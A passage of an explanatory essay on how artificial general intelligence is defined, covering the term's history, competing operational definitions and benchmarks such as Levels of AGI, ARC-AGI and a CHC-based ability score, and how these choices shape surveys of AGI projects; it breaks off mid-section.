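# Defining artificial general intelligence and deciding who counts as building it

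## What AGI means and what a survey of AGI efforts does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason or perform across a wide range of domains. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which works only within one field or set of tasks. Researchers and companies dispute nearly everything beyond that, including how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform, and which people to compare it with. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that several leading AI companies nonetheless say they are racing towards AGI.

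It is hard to say who is building AGI because there is no agreed definition to check against. Anyone who wants to list the efforts has to choose a definition, turn it into a rule for which efforts to include, and accept some odd results in borderline cases.

### Narrow AI and general AI

Chess programs are the standard example of narrow AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) observes that Deep Blue could perhaps also beat him at a few basic tasks such as multiplication, but at nothing else. It could not give an interview or learn a new language, as Kasparov could.

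Before successful chess machines existed, playing chess well seemed to require broad intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that whoever devised such a machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites both predictions. Newell's group did allow that a machine might play superbly by using a trick as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg, which would not help explain how people think. That is roughly what happened, since chess programs search through moves by brute force where human players rely on intuition.

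Combining narrow systems does not obviously produce a general one either. MIRI's example is a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, though MIRI concedes that any particular person has a similar profile. But it might not be able to apply what it learned in one domain to another, or to handle a problem that nobody had prepared it for. Wang and Goertzel write in their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI that most AGI researchers hold similar views and expect a general system to need a different design from the start.

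Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't fit this contrast well. One model can write software, translate a letter and prove a theorem, so it is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but people disagree about whether it is general enough to count as AGI.

### Where the term came from

AI researchers set out to build thinking machines comparable to the human mind in the 1950s, before the term "AGI" existed. Wang and Goertzel describe how several large attempts failed, after which most of the field turned to specific problems and grew wary of ambitious goals. "AGI" became a label for the people who still wanted to build machines with human-like intelligence.

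The earliest known use of the term dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, presented *Nanotechnology and International Security* at a nanotechnology conference. Hardly anyone noticed the paper, which is about arms races. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It had to be able to replace people at work like running a factory, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle, but it did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious.

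The term spread from a second, independent coinage. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on routes to powerful, broadly capable AI, provisionally titled *Real AI*. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI" seemed rude because it implied that other people's systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, were weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for a claim about whether machines really have minds. "General intelligence" also usefully recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's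 paper only some years later.

These dates are approximate. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter written for the same book, already used "AGI" in August 2002, when the book's main title was still *Real AI*. Goertzel says the book was published in 2005, but other accounts, including one he co-wrote, give 2006 or 2007.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, worked with Goertzel to establish AGI as a research field. Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in February 2026), describes a 2006 workshop of around 40 researchers, who did not agree on what AGI was or how to achieve it, and a conference series that began in 2008. According to the organisers' page for AGI-08 (2008), more than 130 people attended the first meeting, and the programme included 49 of 66 submitted papers. The conference was held in Memphis on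 1–3 March, and Wang, Goertzel and Stan Franklin edited the proceedings (*AGI 2008*, in the computer science bibliography dblp). The first issue of the field's journal is dated December 2009 (dblp, *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 1*).

Companies took up the term soon afterwards. Kahn writes that Legg put it on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, and that OpenAI made AGI its explicit mission five years later. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* described AGI as a once fringe idea that had become a rallying cry for the leading laboratories.

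Both the researchers who meet at the AGI conferences and the large companies that train language models now use the term. Many of those researchers work on designs that have little to do with language models. Wang complains that many people treat "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing, unaware that other approaches exist. A list of AGI efforts compiled from the early conference proceedings would probably share few names with one compiled from corporate announcements today.

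### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms overlap with AGI, and how an author distinguishes them can change which projects they list. The distinctions below mostly follow Fitzgerald and colleagues.

Human-level AI is AI with intelligence comparable to that of humans. The term describes how capable a system is, whereas "general" describes how broad its abilities are, so an AI could be general without being very sophisticated. An AI could also be as advanced as a human while thinking in quite different ways, as chess programs do in chess.

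Superintelligence is AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence. Many writers expect it to come from a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself. They usually presume the seed would be an AGI, though it would not have to be. Kahn describes superintelligence more strictly, as AI smarter than all humans combined, and notes that public discussion often fails to distinguish it from AGI.

A brain emulation is a computer version of a biological brain. Some authors class it separately from AGI, but Fitzgerald and colleagues count it as a type of AGI, on the grounds that a working emulation would have general intelligence. This matters because two of the four largest projects on their 2020 list, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, are efforts to model the brain.

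A cognitive architecture is a design for the overall structure of a mind, usually built as software with parts for memory, perception, learning and action. Some architectures are narrow and cover a single process, such as attention or emotion. Others aim to cover all of cognition, and these overlap heavily with AGI. ACT-R, a long-running architecture from psychology, is hard to classify. Its developers use it to simulate how people perceive, remember and act, and they test it against data from human subjects. This could be called an attempt to build a general mind or an attempt to explain the human mind. Wang includes ACT-R among representative AGI projects.

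### What an operational definition is

An operational definition states what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. In everyday speech, "unemployed" means without work, which leaves unclear whether students, retired people and those who have given up looking count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US figures, uses an operational definition. It counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks, and could start one now.

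Two interviewers who apply those checks to the same person should reach the same answer, but the answer sometimes sounds wrong. For example, someone who lost a job a year ago and stopped applying six weeks ago does not count as unemployed, and someone with a few hours of part-time work counts as employed.

The physicist P. W. Bridgman went much further in 1927, arguing that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations that measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) calls this a drastic statement. Operational definitions can be useful even to people who don't accept it. For example, the Bureau's rule can be a good way to count unemployed people without capturing everything "unemployed" means.

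People have proposed operational definitions of AGI too. MIRI's essay sets out four, in what looks like increasing order of difficulty:

- A program talks with judges for 30 minutes and convinces half of them that it is human.
- A robot walks into an unfamiliar American house and works out how to make coffee.
- A robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.
- AI programs become able to do economically important jobs, a test that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested.

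In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested another test to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. An AI would count as AGI if it could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI already existed by this standard, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Kahn writes that few AI researchers accept Fridman's test and that the field has not settled on a replacement, partly because researchers disagree about what intelligence is.

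Tests of this sort, such as having a robot make coffee, check whether AGI has been achieved. Even a perfect test would be little help in compiling a list of AGI efforts, because the list covers people who are trying to build AGI, and they can try for decades without passing any test. The compiler therefore needs an operational definition of an AGI project.

### Lists, reviews and polls

There are three kinds of survey in this field. Some list projects or organisations. Fitzgerald and colleagues, for example, tried to find every active AGI project and record facts about each, such as its country, goals and attention to safety.

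Others are reviews of papers and designs. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2014) covers how researchers had defined AGI, the main types of system design and the available measures of progress. A reviewer can pick the most instructive examples and leave out the rest. Reviews and lists can overlap, since a review of designs usually names the projects behind them, and Fitzgerald and colleagues used earlier reviews to find candidates.

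Polls collect experts' opinions. In 2011 Baum and colleagues asked AGI experts about the relative merits of developing AGI in corporations, open-source communities and the US military, and found that the experts disagreed. A pollster has to decide whom to ask, but not which organisations are building AGI. People who compile lists have to decide this, and so do reviewers, though less strictly, so lists and reviews are the main subject here.

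### The choices behind a list

A landscape survey is a study that tries to list and describe the projects, organisations or papers in a field. The researchers who conduct one face much the same choices as the statisticians who count the unemployed.

A survey of AGI efforts needs a definition of AGI and inclusion criteria derived from it, which are the stated conditions a candidate must meet to be listed. For example, "AI that can reason across a wide range of domains" is a definition, while "The project describes itself as working on AGI" is an inclusion criterion, because a reader can check it on the project's website.

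A survey of AGI efforts must decide what to count as one effort. Unemployment surveys count people, which causes little trouble. For AGI, the unit could be a project, a company, a laboratory, a model or a paper. Google owns DeepMind, which has trained many models and published many papers, so the two companies could account for one entry or thousands, depending on the unit. Goertzel leads both OpenCog, an open-source project, and SingularityNET, an AI platform. Fitzgerald and colleagues list them separately, but a survey that counted research leaders would give them a single entry.

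People surveying AGI efforts also have to decide what evidence to accept. The easiest to find is what an organisation publicly says it is trying to build. But Kahn notes that some computer scientists avoid the term AGI because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable, while critics accuse technology companies of using it to build hype. Relying on self-description will therefore miss some serious work and include some unsupported claims. The alternative is to look at what a project has published or built. Wang lists only projects with ample technical publications, which by his own account leaves out many recent ones.

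The activity window is the period in which a project must show evidence of activity to count as active. The Bureau gives job-seekers four weeks, while Fitzgerald and colleagues gave AGI projects three years and accepted a blog post or an updated website as evidence. Their rule counted a project that publicly disbanded in 2019 as still active in 2020, but a much shorter window would drop a small academic group that publishes every other year.

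A survey's results also depend on where the researchers search, since conference proceedings turn up academics and a database of start-ups turns up companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues used only openly published information and searched mainly in English, so they describe their total as a lower bound.

Some candidates are still borderline because they meet some criteria and fail others, or because there is too little evidence to decide. Goertzel has called the AGI community a "fuzzy set". Fitzgerald and colleagues agree, and they warn that researchers may interpret the same data differently.

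### Why the number matters

One reason to count is the fear of a race. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues analysed the situation with game theory in 2016. Each team wants to finish first and can go faster by skimping on safety, so each has a reason to skimp even though all of them would be better off if none did. Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise the results: the danger rises with the number of teams. It also rises when teams care more about having their own AGI rather than a rival's, and when their capabilities are close together, because a small saving on safety can then decide who wins. (Research on cooperation in other fields is less one-sided about numbers. Small groups often do better when members have to keep an eye on one another, and large groups when the task needs pooled resources.)

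A raw count is a poor input for a model like this, though, because the relevant number is how many teams have a real chance of success. The largest projects on the 2020 list had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, and a hobbyist with a code repository is not a serious competitor to DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues say their method cannot measure how many teams have a real chance, and they offer project size as a rough and possibly misleading substitute.

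Legal scholars have proposed both an international treaty on dangerous AGI research and regulation by the US government alone, and the choice depends partly on where the work happens. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active projects across 37 countries, which suggests that regulation by one country would miss some of them. A survey that counted only the companies training the largest models would find far fewer countries to include in a treaty. The type of institution also matters. Another proposal, review boards at universities, would not cover projects inside private companies.

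## Why researchers do not agree on an operational definition

Most definitions of AGI fit in one sentence and usually leave several choices open. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone checking a system against this would need to know which humans it has to outperform, which work counts and how much of it is "most". They would also need to know whether the system must already be doing the work or only be able to. People who try to be more exact settle these points differently, so they can disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

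### What to measure

One option is to measure how well a system performs tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, grade systems on performance and on generality, and deliberately ignore how the systems work inside. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. Performance has six levels:

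| Level | Performance needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | About as good as a person without the relevant skills, or slightly better |
| 2: Competent | Matches or beats the median skilled adult |
| 3: Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | In the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a Level 4 narrow system. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the language models of around 2024 were general systems but only at Level 1, or "Emerging AGI". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that they also object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels instead.

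The levels are not quite an operational definition. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Morris and colleagues describe what a good set of tests would look like but do not supply one.

OpenAI's charter uses paid work as the measure. So does Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who prefers the term "transformative AI". In Mann's test, an AI agent does a job and passes if the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. As Fletcher and Khan (2026) explain in *Pathways to AGI*, transformative AI arrives when agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. People care about paid work, but Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a mental ability. A machine can displace a worker just by being cheap, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody gets paid.

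Another approach borrows from psychology and checks systems against a list of mental abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, movement and other output), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues think a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

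François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks definitions based on performance measure the wrong thing. A developer can get high scores by using enough training data, so a high score may be a poor guide to how the system would handle something new. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills on tasks it was not prepared for. If two students get the same mark, one after a week of study and the other after ten years, the first has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense.

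Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks try to measure this with visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern changing by an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new case. People find the puzzles easy, and Chollet designed them to resist memorisation and brute-force search. AI systems eventually did very well on the original version, but *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) reports that the same systems scored in the low single digits on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition then reached 24% on the private puzzles. Scores on the first version rose quickly, so that result is a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

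Replacing a benchmark once systems master it keeps the test difficult, but scores on different versions are then not comparable. Critics add that ARC-AGI might measure a knack for one type of puzzle. Chollet has suggested that we will have AGI when nobody can invent tests that are easy for people and impossible for AI, a criterion that does not depend on any single version of the benchmark.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu prefer to define AGI by a system's internal structure. Their "True Intelligence" needs five components: senses that feed into a shared picture of the world, built-in drives, knowledge structures that the system can revise, closely connected specialist parts, and a layer that coordinates them. They argue that a test score mixes up ability with exposure, since a system might fail only because it never encountered the material, or pass only because it did. On their view, a system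 could do every job in the economy and still not qualify. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object in *Unsocial Intelligence* that a definition shouldn't settle in advance whether human-like results require human-like processes, which is an open empirical question.

Wang traces such differences to what researchers want to reproduce from human intelligence, and distinguishes five aims:

- The structure of the brain, as in brain-inspired models such as Hierarchical Temporal Memory.
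- Human behaviour, as in ChatGPT or Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person.
- The capability to solve practical problems, as in AlphaGo.
- A set of mental functions such as learning and reasoning, as in the cognitive architecture Soar.
- A general principle of rational action, as in Wang's own system, NARS.

Wang argues that the approach that works best for one of these aims usually works poorly for the others. If so, the definitions describe different projects, and more careful wording won't produce a single definition.

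### Compared with whom

Companies tend to compare AI with "humans" without specifying which humans. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan note that such a comparison could refer to the best human at each task, a random human or an average one.

The choice of which people to compare an AI with can make an enormous difference. For example, the median adult knows no Finnish, so almost any translation program beats them at translating it, but the median professional Finnish translator is much harder to beat. Morris and colleagues compare AI with skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, which here means someone like the translator. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the US). Few of them know Finnish either, but the proposed tests target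 abilities such as memory and attention more than trained skills.

People also become more capable as their tools and education improve, so the human standard keeps rising. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, describes the extreme case, in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and then using it. To avoid this problem, the report compares AGI with the median individual of today.

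### Universal intelligence

Another way out is to leave people out of the definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

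Here π is the agent, the thing that chooses actions, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent and gives it rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

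The formula adds up an agent's performance in every environment, giving simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in all others. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, gets the highest possible score.

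Nobody can compute Υ, because it depends on K(μ). To find K(μ), you would have to show that no shorter program produces the same description, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. Researchers can only estimate the score from a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such estimates in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and concede that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

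Legg and Hutter don't think the lack of a perfect test counts against their definition. They compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept properly and accept imperfect tests. This is a good argument against treating any one benchmark as the meaning of AGI, but it doesn't help someone who needs to decide whether an actual system is AGI.

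The formula also gives extra weight to simple environments, a choice Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. In an IQ test, for example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also don't know how well a person would score, so the formula cannot be used to tell when a machine has reached human level.

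### How well, and at how many things

Even with a measure and a reference group, researchers still have to choose a threshold. Burnell and colleagues describe two candidates, a system that beats the median person in all ten abilities and one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, but they don't declare either to be AGI. Genewein and colleagues see no need for an exact threshold, because intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is a continuum and they only need AGI to be clearly below superintelligence.

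Whether a system qualifies also depends on how its scores are combined. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile in nine abilities and the 5th percentile in memory. Its average is about the 90th percentile, but it fails any rule that requires at least the median in every ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule, in which a system's worst result in each family of abilities must reach the threshold.

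Most people would also fail a rule like that. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so the real share is higher, but it must still be below half. Requiring "most" tasks, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, is more lenient and lets a system qualify despite a serious gap in its abilities.

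Even Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind together, define AGI differently. Legg co-wrote the report by Genewein and colleagues, in which AGI means median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Hassabis sets a higher bar, requiring a system to have all the cognitive capabilities that people have. A system could meet Legg's definition years before one meets Hassabis's, so the two could agree completely about the technology and still give different dates for AGI.

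Legg's own papers do not quite match either. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, define AGI by the abilities of the median person and equate it with Level 2 of "Levels of AGI", which Legg also co-wrote. But Level 2 requires the performance of the median skilled adult, which for many tasks is far above that of the median person.

### Able now, or able to learn

Legg and Hutter point out that definitions of intelligence differ on whether a young child, who learns fast but cannot yet do much, is as intelligent as an adult. They argue that being able to solve a hard problem at once may only reflect experience, while solving it eventually may take no intelligence at all, since blindly trying every possibility can work. They conclude that what matters is how quickly an agent adapts.

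The same split runs through the word "general". Wang distinguishes four readings of it:

- The system can solve all problems. Critics attack this version, but Wang says no AGI researcher has proposed it.
- The system can solve all problems that humans can solve. This is the common reading, and it makes language models look like the right path.
- The system can solve all problems that a computer could in principle solve. AIXI is general in this sense, but nobody can build it.
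- The system can try to solve any problem that someone can represent to it. NARS is general in this sense. Critics find the idea vague, and such a system might not resemble a human in behaviour or ability.

In 2007 Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI needs only the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". By that standard, a newly switched-on system that knows nothing could be an AGI, while a language model with expert knowledge of every field might not be if it could not learn from new experience. Most companies' definitions would instead count the language model and exclude the new system.

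Economic definitions have a similar problem. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold common in forecasting, AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. Because the threshold depends on what AI could feasibly automate, AI could cross it while nearly everyone still had a job.

### Small changes in wording

A 2023 poll of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, shows how much wording can matter even when two descriptions seem to mean the same thing. The researchers estimated when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, Aguilera Briones reports.

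The main difference is that the earlier date is for tasks and the later one is for full automation of labor, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap. Logically there should be no gap, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate chores, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and judges. Whatever the reason, a change of wording moved the median by 69 years, so anyone quoting expert opinion on AGI needs to give the question as well as the date.

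### One claim under six approaches

Aguilera Briones has tried to show systematically how whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. His framework, DAF-AGI, sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sixth position that rejects any threshold. He then takes the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against all six.

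| What counts as an achievement | Example | Does the claim pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance on tasks | Popular claims that AI beats people at most tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Paid work | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence on replacing workers |
| Position on a scale | "Levels of AGI" | No, only "Emerging" |
| Profile of mental abilities | A ten-ability score based on human intelligence tests | No, because of weak long-term memory |
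| Efficiency at learning new skills | ARC-AGI | No, because of low scores on new puzzles |
| Nothing | Critics who think no shared definition is possible | No verdict |

The claim passes under only one family of definitions, the one based on task performance. Aguilera Briones also rates the definitions on five criteria, including whether competent people would agree on the outcome and whether the comparison group is clear. The task-performance family gets the lowest mark on four of the five, and no family gets top marks on all of them.

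These results need some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring alone, and he says that independent raters still need to test the framework. He also wrote the claim, as a summary of arguments people were making, and a claim about "many" tasks is almost bound to fail a definition that requires breadth. The evidence comes from sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might turn some of the failures into passes. Still, the comparison shows that people can accept the same test results and disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

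Aguilera Briones also considers the reply that the stricter definitions may be too strict, and that a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should count, whatever its memory is like. He grants that this reply has force. But it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and he thinks people should make it openly.

### Why the disagreement lasts

Researchers may disagree on a definition simply because the science is young. Legg and Veness wrote in 2011 that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress, which suggests that better theory and better tests would help. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

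But better measurement would not settle every disagreement. After a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, Aguilera Briones writes, people largely agreed about what the model could do but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar point mathematically. In its framework, a claim that a system is AGI has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success, and how much computing power and other resources the system may use. Majumdar proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as AGI. The proof applies to Majumdar's own formal definition, but the underlying problem is general, because measuring how a system does on a given mix of tasks can't show whether that mix is the right one.

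Perhaps, then, the disagreement is about values. In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly. Evidence doesn't end the dispute because the words praise as well as describe, so to call something a democracy is partly to approve of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is similar. They call it a "thick" concept, one that combines description with evaluation, and they find value judgements in most definitions of AGI:

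- A definition based on paid work treats unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, as less important.
- Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills, while the coffee test, an idea of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the omission as a judgement that mental work matters more, since physical tasks are no harder to test.
- Legg and Hutter count an agent as intelligent if it achieves its goals, whatever they are. An agent that fills the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent by this standard. Someone who thinks intelligence includes knowing which goals are worthwhile would disagree.

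Aguilera Briones thinks AGI only partly fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. For instance, one of Gallie's conditions is that the rival parties share a model example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they share one for general intelligence.

Researchers disagree on a definition of AGI partly because nobody has the authority to set an official one. Value judgements don't fully explain the disagreement, since people agree on other definitions that involve them. For example, people can reasonably object to how the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines unemployment, but the US still has an official rate because the Bureau has the authority to publish one.

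Companies' interests may help explain why there is no agreed definition. Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions political instruments that draw attention to some abilities and legitimise existing business models. Money can depend directly on the wording. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, reportedly signed an agreement that tied the definition of AGI to $100 billion in profits. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claims that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

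Aguilera Briones notes, however, that a company's interests can change, since it may want AGI to seem close when it is raising money and distant when it is facing regulators. Commercial interests also cannot explain why the 40 researchers at the 2006 workshop, held long before the current boom, could not agree on a definition. Most likely, people disagreed at first because they wanted to build different things, and they still disagree because nobody can impose a definition and some companies benefit from not having one.

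### Living with the term or dropping it

Some researchers think the vagueness does little harm. Genewein and colleagues use an informal definition throughout a long report on life after AGI, and their argument doesn't depend on exactly where AGI begins. Wang mentions others who call the vagueness "a feature, not a bug" and argue that AGI is already here.

The claim that AGI has arrived now has prominent supporters. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that existing language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that we already have it by some standards, and has compared Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers. Chen and colleagues argue in *Nature* that frontier models meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. They assess the models against a series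 of increasingly demanding tiers rather than a single test.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that a series of tests is only as good as its tests, and that many benchmarks don't measure what they seem to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said the models had the most important parts of AGI, they were judging that these weaknesses mattered less. Wang thinks that without a consensus, announcements that AGI has arrived are "only personal opinions".

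In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, and let more disciplines and communities help choose those goals. They think the word "AGI" makes people believe they share a goal when they don't, and that it encourages badly designed experiments, because a vague hypothesis is hard to refute. They also describe a "generality debt", in which developers appeal to a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

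They object to making one contested idea the goal of a whole field, but they don't argue for dropping every disputed word. They accept that arguing about terms like privacy and fairness, which are also contested, can be useful. Someone could agree with all of this and still need the term AGI to describe companies that say they are building it.

Abandoning the word would not end the work, either. Mann's "transformative AI" covers much the same ground as OpenAI's AGI.

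## Two attempts at a definition precise enough to apply

In October 2025, 33 researchers published a scoring system that expresses how close an AI system is to AGI as a percentage. OpenAI and Microsoft had needed a yes-or-no definition of AGI since 2019, because their contract gave Microsoft different rights before and after AGI.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the paper's score.

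That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which comes from more than a century of research using factor analysis. Researchers give many people a wide range of mental tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who can repeat long lists of digits are also good at repeating sentences, but only slightly better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, the two repetition tests probably draw on a shared ability.

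CHC theory arranges the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as working memory and visual processing. General intelligence is at the top, because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Since about 2000, the designers of nearly all major individually administered intelligence tests have followed the theory, openly or implicitly.

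Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten abilities from CHC theory and gave each of them 10 points, so a perfect score is 100%. (Google DeepMind's later list also has ten abilities, but they are a different ten.) They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
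| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
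| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points available for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, all of which a model can learn largely from text. It scores 28 of the 70 points available in the other areas.

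These scores come from the current version of the paper. The first version gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, which some later work cites. In August 2026 the paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the much stronger models of 2026 have no official score.

### How a task becomes a point

Each ability splits into smaller parts worth a few points, and a system earns the points by reaching a stated level. The rules vary a lot:

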